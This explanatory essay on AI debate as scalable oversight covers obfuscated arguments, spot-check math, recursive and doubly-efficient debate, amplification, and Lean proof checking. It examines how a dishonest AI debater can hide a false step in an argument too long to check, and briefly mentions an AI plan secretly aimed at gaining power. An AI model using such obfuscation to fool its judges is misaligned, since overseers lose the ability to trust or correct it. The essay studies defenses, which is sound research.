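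In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can reliably make obfuscated arguments. The team had come up with a number of them and looked them over. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered "not systematically." An experienced physics teacher might have found some of the flaws quickly. Barnes thought that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious if it avoided the simpler approach through energy, but didn't know what would look suspicious in quantum physics. The human debates could also have understated the problem, since Barnes suspected that AI systems might be better than people at building such arguments.

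The tactic was less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, where a dishonest debater can also be vague or change the subject. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues later ran human debates of this kind about short stories and did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Their debaters could show the judge exact quotations, and the judge could ask questions. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and each debater had read the whole story, so an honest debater could usually check a false claim against the text. Debaters in the physics debates had no text in which to look up the flaw.

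## Why a judge cannot easily tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one

Obfuscated arguments would be a smaller problem if judges could recognize them. A judge could refuse to accept any argument of that kind and go on trusting the rest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this doesn't always work, because some honest arguments look the same. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. For some true claims, the only argument a judge can follow is a long one in which every step has to hold.
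2. A dishonest debater can give a false claim an argument that looks the same.
3. Checking a few of the steps barely helps the judge tell the two apart.
4. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there were one.

Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim with a long, complicated argument, and Bob lies by saying that the argument almost certainly contains a mistake but is too long for him to find it. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is reliable, and another who says it isn't.

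### True claims with only long arguments

Experts often have short reasons for what they believe, but those reasons use concepts a layperson doesn't have. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they can prove step by step to a layperson, with the same confidence, in a reasonable time. To explain an argument to a layperson, an expert has to rebuild it from simpler pieces. The rebuilt argument may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning, so the expert's skill may not help much in finding a mistake in it.

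*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem in terms of computation. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, an AI's reasoning can be at most polynomially shorter than a version made of steps that a person can judge, but that difference can still be huge. For example, if the number of steps in the human version is the cube of the number the AI needs, an argument that takes the AI 10,000 steps has a trillion steps in the human version.

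*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that Alice needs only one argument that can survive small errors, even if her other arguments are fragile, and that training would push her to look for it. For example, a medical claim might rest on dozens of studies, with no single study mattering much. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough, but they had worked mainly on a small set of physics problems. Their premise is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many true claims are affected.

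### Banning suspicious arguments

Barnes told Filan that debates could have monitors who look for anything suspicious, and that organizers could ban whole styles of argument. These measures should work against the factoring example. For arguments in ordinary language, the monitors would need to find a feature that obfuscated arguments have and honest ones lack.

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. First, an obfuscated argument usually isn't the reason anyone came to believe the conclusion. Honest debaters also leave out their real reasons when those reasons are intuitions or shortcuts that they can't justify to the judge. Second, obfuscated arguments are long and fail if one step fails. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew as trees, an error at any one of many nodes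 could also undermine the whole argument.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater wouldn't be able to explain the suspicion. A physicist might only be able to say that, after working on many similar problems, they feel this approach will get messy. An obfuscated argument can look odd to every expert and still succeed, as long as they can't explain to the judge why. A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest argument of being obfuscated, and the judge then has to settle that accusation too.

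In a later comment, Barnes was more hopeful and suggested that people can build obfuscated arguments only in particular circumstances, which researchers might learn to recognize. To build one, Alice has to spread the chance of an error over many leaves, so that each leaf has only a small chance of being wrong. This is easy with ranges of numbers. In other subjects it might be hard, and the honest debater might be able to show that. Barnes proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether anything prevents it.

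Brown-Cohen replied that weak obfuscation, as in the cheapest-flight example, is probably common, but that a longer search can expose it. Factoring is different because there is a very wide gap between having nothing and having a factor, so a search that runs twice as long will most likely still produce nothing. Brown-Cohen thought someone would have to show that such wide gaps occur only together with extra structure that the honest debater can exploit. Factoring has such a structure, since Bob can make up hard problems with known answers, but he can't do that for the hash problem.

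### What 50 spot checks reveal

A judge who can't tell whether an argument is honest by looking at it can still check some of its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold. An honest argument has no false steps, while an obfuscated one has a single false step, and nobody knows which it is. A judge who checks 50 steps at random finds the false one 5% of the time.

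The other 95% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct. If the judge began by thinking that the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{honest} \mid 50 \text{ correct steps}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51$$

So 50 checks have moved the judge from 50% to about 51%. To become confident, the judge has to check nearly everything:

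| Steps checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding the false step | Confidence that the argument is honest if all checked steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 51% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 90% | 91% |
| 990 | 99% | 99% |

If an argument had a million steps, checking 50 and finding them all correct would raise the judge's confidence to only 50.001%. Checking works much better if a false conclusion needs many false steps. If 100 of 1,000 steps were false, 50 random checks would miss all of them only about once in 200 tries.

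Li and colleagues proved that choosing the 50 steps cleverly instead of at random doesn't help the judge in the worst case. Their theorem covers a judge who sees the whole argument, chooses each step in light of earlier answers, questions Alice freely, and has help from an honest Bob. However the judge and Bob use the 50 checks they share, the judge will accept some obfuscated version at most 5 percentage points less often than the honest argument. A judge who accepts the honest argument 90% of the time must therefore accept some obfuscated version at least 85% of the time.

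If a judge checks 50 steps out of 1,000, then however the judge chooses them, at least one step has no more than a 5% chance of being checked, and the false step may be that one. But the theorem assumes that the only way to learn whether a step is true is to ask a human to judge it. A judge who knew where mistakes in physics usually occur could do better, at least until dishonest debaters learned to put their doubtful steps elsewhere.

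### When failing to find a flaw is evidence

Bob may know a lot about where mistakes occur. If he is a good physicist, has studied Alice's argument, and still can't find a mistake, the judge might conclude that there isn't one.

How much Bob's failure to find a flaw should count depends on how likely he was to find one if it existed. Suppose the judge again starts at 50%. If Bob would have found a flaw 90% of the time, his failure should make the judge about 91% confident in Alice. If he would have found it only 5% of the time, the judge should again be at 51%. The judge needs to know which case this is, and the debaters will disagree about that too. Alice will say any flaw would be easy to find, and Bob will say it would be very hard.

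In the factoring example, an honest debater can probably settle this by pointing out that the proof behind the primality test is short. Barnes and Christiano describe three situations in which an honest debater can't do the same:

- The argument is so unwieldy that the other side really might have missed a flaw.
- The honest debater doesn't know whether the other side would have found one.
- The honest debater knows, but only from experience with many similar cases, and can't convey this to the judge.

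The judge could try to measure how well debaters find hidden facts by giving them problems with known answers, as in the proposal to test Alice with Bob's own primes. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* objected that a fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the test problems were about as hard as the ones in her argument, and that the researchers had no useful way to formalize that assumption.

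A fixed burden of proof doesn't solve the problem either. If the judge accepts an argument until someone points to a flaw in it, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever someone claims it contains a flaw, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long honest argument by making that claim.

### Writing everything down

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. Bob could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but only if the complete argument is short enough to write down.

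Barnes and Christiano noted that debate adds little if there is enough computing time to write out and check every step. The developers can then train a model to imitate a human judge and have it read both arguments in full.

This is why the claim about what debate can settle was weakened from PSPACE to MA. Under the original theorem, a debate of 40 rounds could settle a computation of about a trillion steps, because Bob could always say which half contained the error. If he can't, the judge can rely only on arguments that someone can write out and check in full, and MA is the class of problems that have such arguments.

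An AI could still write an argument of ten million steps and a second AI could check it, though no person would have time to read it. But the original hope was that debate could handle far larger arguments. In a tree with ten subclaims per claim, each extra level adds one round to a debate but makes the written argument ten times as long, so ten extra levels make it ten billion times as long. Barnes and Christiano expected that people could trust an argument only if it was small compared with the computing power used in training, or so robust that only a large number of flaws could overturn it.

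### Rejecting lies and losing truths

When an argument is long, fragile and too large to check in full, the judge must risk either accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rejecting all such arguments ensures soundness, since no obfuscated argument can succeed, but it sacrifices completeness, because honest debaters lose whenever a true claim has no better argument.

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* rejects arguments that small errors can overturn, even when both debaters know that the conclusion is true. Li and colleagues think this is a natural restriction when the steps depend on human judgment. In their example, Alice claims that most of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption, because 50 out of 99 do. A mistake about just one of those papers would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50.

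People have good reason to distrust such arguments even when nobody is lying. If they judge each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they judge all 1,000 steps correctly is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar view while studying a single AI that must convince a judge without an opponent. They argue that a result wasn't very meaningful if it changes when a few human answers change. They suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes random errors of judgment rarer, but it doesn't help the judge find a false step that nobody has asked about.

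Mathematical proofs are an exception, since people rightly trust long proofs even though one false step can ruin them. The prover-estimator paper suggests handling them separately. Debaters would have to prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and would use debate for claims that depend on human judgment. That would recover some of the lost truths, but not claims whose only arguments are long chains of fairly reliable but informal steps, like many of the arguments in the physics debates.

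A judge who rejects Alice's argument should leave open whether her claim is true. If the judge took the rejection as proof that her claim was false, training would reward the wrong answer whenever her claim was true.

Even then, rejecting fragile arguments isn't always the cautious choice. In an example Barnes gave Filan, one AI proposes a plan, and another warns that the plan's real purpose is to gain power. The overseer rejects the plan if the critic can support the warning, and accepts it if the critic can't and the plan otherwise looks good. If the warning is true but only a long, fragile argument supports it, a strict judge will dismiss it and the dangerous plan will go ahead. To avoid this, the overseer would have to make the AI that proposed the plan prove that it was safe, and would then lose some good plans.

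### Knowledge learned from many examples

Knowledge that comes from experience is the hardest kind to defend in a debate. In Barnes's example, a debater thinks a physics problem will be easier to solve by looking at energy than by adding up forces. The debater has no proof, only the experience that the energy approach worked better on past problems. The opponent replies that, in their experience, forces work better.

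In principle, debate could handle this in the same way as the shop receipts. Alice states how often her approach succeeded in each half of the training examples, and Bob challenges whichever figure is wrong. But an AI that learns efficiently retains the approach without a record of which examples it worked on. Bob may be sure that Alice's overall figure is too high without knowing which half she has misstated. Rechecking all the training data would settle it, but doing so every time such a claim came up would be impractical.

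Translation might be an even harder case. An AI could learn a language only from text in that language, then translate it without being able to justify its translations in a way a judge could follow. But Barnes suspected that lying might be difficult here too, because a false account of what the words meant would soon contradict itself. If so, a judge might catch a dishonest translator through inconsistencies, even though an honest one couldn't prove that a translation was right.

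Barnes and Christiano were also looking for a way to check this kind of knowledge without defending it again in every debate. One idea, which Barnes explained to Filan, is imitative generalization. Suppose an AI has to label dog breeds, and every husky in its training photos is standing in snow. An ordinary network might learn to label any dog in snow a husky. Under imitative generalization, the AI searches for a written guide that helps people label the training photos correctly. People also judge in advance how plausible the guide is, and they would find a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog more plausible than a rule about snow. They then use the guide to label new photos, and the AI learns from their labels.

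For harder subjects, the guide could be too long for anyone to read, so debaters would argue over whether parts of it were plausible and how well it fit the data. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work. The guide would need to be in a form that people could understand and that a computer could improve about as easily as it trains a neural network.

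## Breaking an argument into parts

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can write out only the part they disagree about. In recursive debate, Alice supports her claim with a few subclaims, Bob picks one, Alice supports that one, and so on. This makes enormous arguments easy to check, as long as Bob can tell which subclaim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program and another AI reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer objects to a step that calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the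 rest of the program.

### One path through the tree

Each round of a recursive debate has three steps:

1. Alice divides the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says whether each is true or false.
2. The judge checks that these answers, combined by the agreed rule, give the answer Alice is defending. If they don't, she loses immediately.
3. Bob picks one subclaim, and it becomes the claim for the next round.

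After $d$ rounds, one human judgment settles the remaining claim. Li and colleagues also let the agreed rule reject some correct ways of dividing a claim, if people would struggle to verify that the parts settle whether the whole claim is true.

As with the shop receipts, step 2 ensures that if Alice's answer about the claim is wrong, at least one of her answers about the subclaims is wrong too.

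In the earlier tree with a million leaves, Alice writes only 60 subclaims. With 12 levels instead of six, she writes 120 and the tree has a trillion leaves. But these savings help only if Bob follows the lie at every level. Suppose each false claim has exactly one false subclaim. If Bob has to pick at random, he catches Alice with probability

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{q} \times \frac{1}{q} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{q}}_{d \text{ rounds}} = \frac{1}{q^d}$$

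If Alice loses only one debate in a million, as she would with six levels, training will hardly discourage her from lying.

Bob doesn't have to be perfect, though. The table shows his chance of catching Alice when he has the same chance of picking the false subclaim in every round:

| Chance of picking the false subclaim | Chance of catching Alice after 6 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
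| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 10% (a random pick out of ten) | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |

If Bob is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are independent, he could repeat a six-round debate three times and have about a 90% chance of catching Alice at least once. His mistakes might not be independent, since if he misunderstands the subject, he could make the same mistake every time.

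*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats debate as a shortcut that should give nearly the same answers as a much slower procedure, which expands the whole tree of subarguments. The answers differ when an obfuscated argument wins, because expanding the whole tree would have exposed the flaw.

### Short reasoning with a long explanation

An AI may need the shortcut even when its own reasoning is short. If it reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, it might recognize a badly designed study at once because it has seen thousands of others, while a person would have to go through the recruitment, the dropouts and the statistics to reach the same conclusion.

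*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with two oracles. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$ still stands for human judgment, and a second oracle, $D$, stands for what the AI can tell from its learned shortcuts. Both can now return 1 for yes, 0 for no, or $\bot$ for "I don't know". The AI knows every human judgment, so $D$ can answer every question that $\mathcal{O}$ can, but it can also answer questions that $\mathcal{O}$ can't.

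People can still check an answer from $D$ if someone spells it out in smaller steps. In the model, a question of length $\ell$ takes about $c(\ell)$ such steps, for some function $c$. In the simplest case, the AI's reasoning takes $t$ steps, each question it puts to $D$ has length $t$, and $c(t) = t$. The complete version that people can check then has about $t^2$ steps, or 100 million if $t$ is 10,000.

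A debate with two levels avoids most of this work. Alice writes out her own $t$ steps, Bob points to one, Alice explains that one in another $t$ steps, and Bob points to a step that the judge can check. Alice writes $2t$ steps in total, or 20,000. The post extends this to a series of oracles, each of which people can explain using the one below it. With $k$ levels, the debate takes about $k \times t$ steps and the complete explanation takes about $t^k$. For three levels, the debate takes about 30,000 steps and the complete explanation about a trillion.

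However, even this two-level debate fails, because $D$ can return $\bot$. When every question went to $\mathcal{O}$, both debaters could predict what a person would say, so Bob could check each of Alice's answers against his own. Now Alice can answer "yes" or "no" when the honest answer is "I don't know". In the worst case, she does this for every question and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Neither debater knows which one, so Bob has to ask for all $t$ steps to be spelled out, which brings the total work back to $t^2$.

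### Testing Alice on a problem Bob has already solved

Bob does know that Alice is bluffing. The same post turns the idea of testing her with his own primes into a general rule for debates. Bob may make up a similar problem, along with a secret that gives him the answer, and put the problem to a fresh copy of Alice. The post calls such a problem a trapdoor instance. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can continue the debate on that question, where he knows the truth. Otherwise, he has to attack a step in the original argument, as before.

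This works only if Bob can produce the question and its answer together, and if Alice can't distinguish his question from those that come up in real debates. Factoring seems to allow both. For example, with small primes, Bob multiplies 89 by 97 and asks the copy whether 8,633 has a factor between 68 and 92. An Alice who answers "no" for every range will answer "no" here, and Bob can refute her by producing 89. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, she could not find the factor before answering.

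Bob has to choose his primes in the same way as whoever made the original number. If his were always unusually close together, for example, Alice might recognize the test, admit that she doesn't know the answer, and go on bluffing in real debates.

For the problem with a cryptographic hash, Bob can't make a test at all. Let $h$ be the scrambling function, which turns two strings of $n$ bits into one string of $n$ bits. The problem is:

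$$\text{given a random } x, \text{ find } w \text{ such that } h(x, w) = 00\ldots0$$

Finding $w$ means trying values until the output is all zeros, which takes about $10^{30}$ tries for $n = 100$. Bob would need about as many tries to create a single test with a known answer.

The test becomes easy if the problem instead gives both $x$ and a target $y$, and asks for a $w$ such that $h(x, w) = y$. Bob picks $x$ and $w$ at random, computes $y$, and gives Alice $x$ and $y$. To Alice, $y$ looks like any other random string. The post suggests that the freedom to choose the output makes the difference. Bob has similar freedom in the social network example for NP, where he can take a random network and add friendships until 300 people of his choice are all friends with each other.

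The post also tries to guarantee this freedom by assuming that a type of question and its opposite come up about equally often. Bob could then draw a map and a route, and ask whichever question his route answers. If the route is short, he asks whether there is a route of at most that length. If it is long, he asks whether there is a route longer than some limit that never visits the same place twice. Computers find shortest routes easily, but finding longest routes is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An honest Alice who is excellent at finding short routes could fail Bob's test, so the assumption is too strict.

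Even where Bob can make a good test, the copy of Alice can still answer "I don't know". The reader who made this objection also pointed out that Alice may know something special about the original problem. For example, if she made the original number herself, she would know its factors, and the judge would learn nothing from her ignorance about Bob's number. The trapdoor proposal therefore helps with some kinds of problem, but there is no general way yet to tell which kinds come up in real debates.

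### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification, a rival proposal for scalable oversight, also breaks hard questions into parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person answer a hard question with help from several copies of an AI. The person thinks of useful subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant when the cycle repeats.

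At first, the AI answers at random and learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. Later it can handle questions that the person would split into subquestions once, then twice, and so on. If all goes well, it ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of that person, without building the full tree of subquestions for each question.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the other needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can break real problems into parts.

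Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. Both methods can in theory handle the problems in PSPACE, but debate sometimes needs a much shallower tree. Amplification needs ten levels to find the best of 1,024 vacation destinations by comparing two at a time, as in a knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names the one she claims is best, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

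Amplification can go wrong in the same way, even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the person keeps splitting it into questions about smaller ranges of possible factors. For almost every small range, the right answer is "no factor here", so the AI learns to give that answer for all of them. Combining these answers leads to the false conclusion that the number is prime. Training would correct the AI only if it happened to include a range that contains a factor.

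Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification. A comment on their post described the amplification version as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the AI can't answer. Overseers can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding all of it.

### Judging a step without seeing the rest

Debate and amplification also need people to judge the parts correctly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking a complex task into many small, mostly independent ones. Irving and colleagues hoped that people could correctly judge even steps full of unfamiliar words. For example, someone who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still follow the inference that a thing is unique because it is a left adjoint and left adjoints are unique.

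Ought (2020), a research organization, tested whether people could judge arguments about movie reviews in this way. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four people rated each step without seeing the other steps, and an argument passed only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims.

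People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, and a passing score chosen afterward to fit the data, the method accepted one of the 25 false claims but only ten of the 24 true ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Three other ways of setting the passing score gave 55%, 59% and 67%. The judges disagreed so much that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with about four steps.

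Some false claims passed even though the opposing expert knew what was wrong with them. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, based on quotations that called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from the full review, which mentioned that one of them had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered and the expert could reply only with short quotations. This isn't an obfuscated argument, since the expert knew where the flaw was. A longer reply would probably have solved the problem, and Ought proposed letting the experts add explanations.

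Irving and colleagues describe a harder case, in which each step of an argument is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. Suppose Alice predicts the result of a random process and gets to choose the outcome of each random event. If she says that a fair coin will land heads on each toss, no single choice is unreasonable. After 20 tosses, though, her prediction has less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, and Bob can't point to any one toss as the mistake. With coins, he could point to the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues doubt that a similar check exists in general, and they leave how to design a good debate about random processes as an open problem.

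## Writing out the whole argument

Recursive debate fails when Bob can't tell which subclaim is false. If Alice has to write out her entire argument, Bob can check all of it before he objects to anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a protocol on this idea, which they call doubly-efficient debate:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
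3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

The judge reads only the disputed step and the few earlier lines it uses. This kind of debate is called doubly efficient because the judge does very little work and the honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to answer the question. In the original theorem about debate, both debaters had unlimited computing power.

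*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example of an error that a quick reading would miss. Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York, drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realize how much. If an AI drafted the laws, a lawyer would have to read every line to rule out such a phrase. With a second AI that knew as much about drafting as Moses did, the lawyer would only need to read the phrase it pointed to.

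### A review of caffeine studies

In the main example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives an AI a plan for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies:

1. Find the studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods.
3. Keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
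4. Pool the results with a standard statistical model, and look for reasons why the studies differ.

Human judgment determines whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice predicts what people would say and writes down each prediction with the text from the study that supports it.

Suppose there are 400 studies and each requires five judgments, so Alice's write-up contains 2,000 judgments. Caffeine has no effect, but Alice wants to report that it helps. She leaves out a sound trial that found no benefit, claiming that its methods are flawed. Bob works through the same 2,000 judgments, disagrees about that trial, and points to it. One person reads the entry on that trial, and Alice loses. If she had followed the plan honestly, Bob could not have pointed to a wrong step.

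Alice can write the plan herself instead of getting it from the researcher, and justify each part of it. Bob can then object to a step in the justification as well as to a step in the review.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a program can answer the question in $T$ steps, where asking for a human judgment counts as one step. Let $\ell$ be the length of each question it asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this debate has perfect completeness and soundness ($c = 1$ and $s = 0$), at the following cost:

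| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | Proportional to $T \log T$ |
| Judge's computing time | Proportional to $\ell \log T$ |
| Human judgments | At most one |

The logarithm comes from the need for the debaters and the judge to keep track of positions in the argument. In a million-step argument, writing down a position takes about 20 bits. An argument ten times as long still needs only one human judgment. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

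The proof is short. If Alice's final answer is wrong, her write-up must differ somewhere from what the program would have produced. Bob runs the program and compares its output with her write-up line by line. Every line before the first difference is right, so the mistake is in the first line that differs, and the judge will see it. Finding the mistake takes Bob about as much work as it would have taken Alice to answer honestly.

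Obfuscation doesn't arise here because Alice must write out every step, and each step has to be small enough for the judge to check. She can no longer defend the claim that 8,051 is prime with a few ranges of possible factors. She has to list all 88 divisions, including the false statement that 83 does not divide 8,051, and Bob finds that statement by doing the same 88 divisions. For RSA-2048 she would need about $10^{308}$ lines, so she can't make the argument.

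During training, a person settles the disputed step. If a model that imitates a human judge read everything instead, nobody would catch its errors. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without people and trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection.

The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments perfectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. If Bob mispredicted 1% of the 2,000 judgments, Alice's one lie would be among about 21 steps that looked wrong to him. Unless he knew which of his predictions to trust, he would again have to guess which step was the lie.

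### When people disagree

People disagree on questions like "Does this study have a clear flaw?" In a second version of the protocol, the human-judgment oracle answers yes with some probability, and Alice has to state that probability at each step. For example, she might say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, many raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

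If Bob doesn't object, the review needs a yes or a no to continue. If Alice chose, she would pick whichever suited her. Irving and colleagues left this problem with coin tosses open. So a copy of each debater separately names a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 add up to 1.43, which leaves 0.43. That is less than Alice's 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. As long as one number is random, the result is random too, and the other debater can't influence it.

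Small errors in the probabilities can add up over many steps, so this theorem needs an extra condition. Let $\mathcal{O}'$ be any other oracle, with slightly different probabilities. The reasoning is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\left|P_{\mathcal{O}}(\text{final answer is yes}) - P_{\mathcal{O}'}(\text{final answer is yes})\right| < K\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question. With $K = 1$, if the probability of every judgment shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than one point.

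Under this condition, the number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ but doesn't depend on $T$. It grows with the square because a larger $K$ requires the judge to measure the share of raters more precisely, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many raters. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

This number can be constant and still be huge. With the constants in the paper and $K = 1$, the judge has to compare Alice's probability with the raters' verdicts to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes

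$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

judgments to settle one disputed step. People could do the whole caffeine review themselves with 2,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean with different constants, and a developer could accept a wider margin and give up the formal guarantee. A thousand raters would be enough to measure the share to within about three points.

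For some arguments, $K$ is also large. In the earlier chain of 1,000 steps, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the reliability of each judgment lowers the chance that all of them are right from 100% to 37%. $K$ must therefore be more than 630, so the judge would need about 400,000 times as many judgments as with $K = 1$. Even ignoring the constants, the protocol saves human effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. The first theorem covers such a chain only because it assumes that human judgments never vary.

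### Arguments too long to write

This remedy requires Alice to write out the version of her argument that people can check, even if her own reasoning was short. In the earlier example, that version had a trillion steps. At 20 words per step, she would have to write 20 trillion words for a single debate, and training would need a great many debates.

An honest Alice can't win when her argument is too long to write out, even though she is right. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't go beyond MA, the class to which Barnes and Christiano had already lowered their hopes. It is still an improvement within that class because people no longer have to check the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy when nobody could write out the full argument.

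### Proofs that software can check

If software can check the steps, it can check all of them, so nobody has to find the wrong one first. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. It rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow logically from what came before. Alice's argument that 8,051 is prime would fail at the line about 83 even if Bob said nothing.

For a long time, the obstacle was the human labor of writing such proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The model followed a 1995 account of the original proof rather than discovering its own, as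 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how regularly the primes are spread out. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and came with no readable paper. A person reading one line per second without a break would need almost 200 days to finish it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took 28 minutes.

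The next day, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. A team at Anthropic soon cut it to about 76,000 lines, but people still couldn't follow it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a 265-page explanation, drafted two days after the release, that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

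A judge in a debate would like this kind of confidence, which spot checks could never have provided. People can be sure that the conclusion is true without trusting the AI that wrote the argument, even though nobody understands the argument yet.

Their confidence depends on the checker. In July 2026, a bug led the Lean kernel to accept an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura, Lean's creator, reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers fixed the bug an hour after someone identified it. Lean now comes with several independent checkers. One of them, described in de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), has a machine-checked proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes of this kind. Breitner, who created that checker, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not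 yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### What a checker cannot settle

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version that looks correct at first glance:

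$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3, \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as properly written.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to check, and a very short proof would pass.

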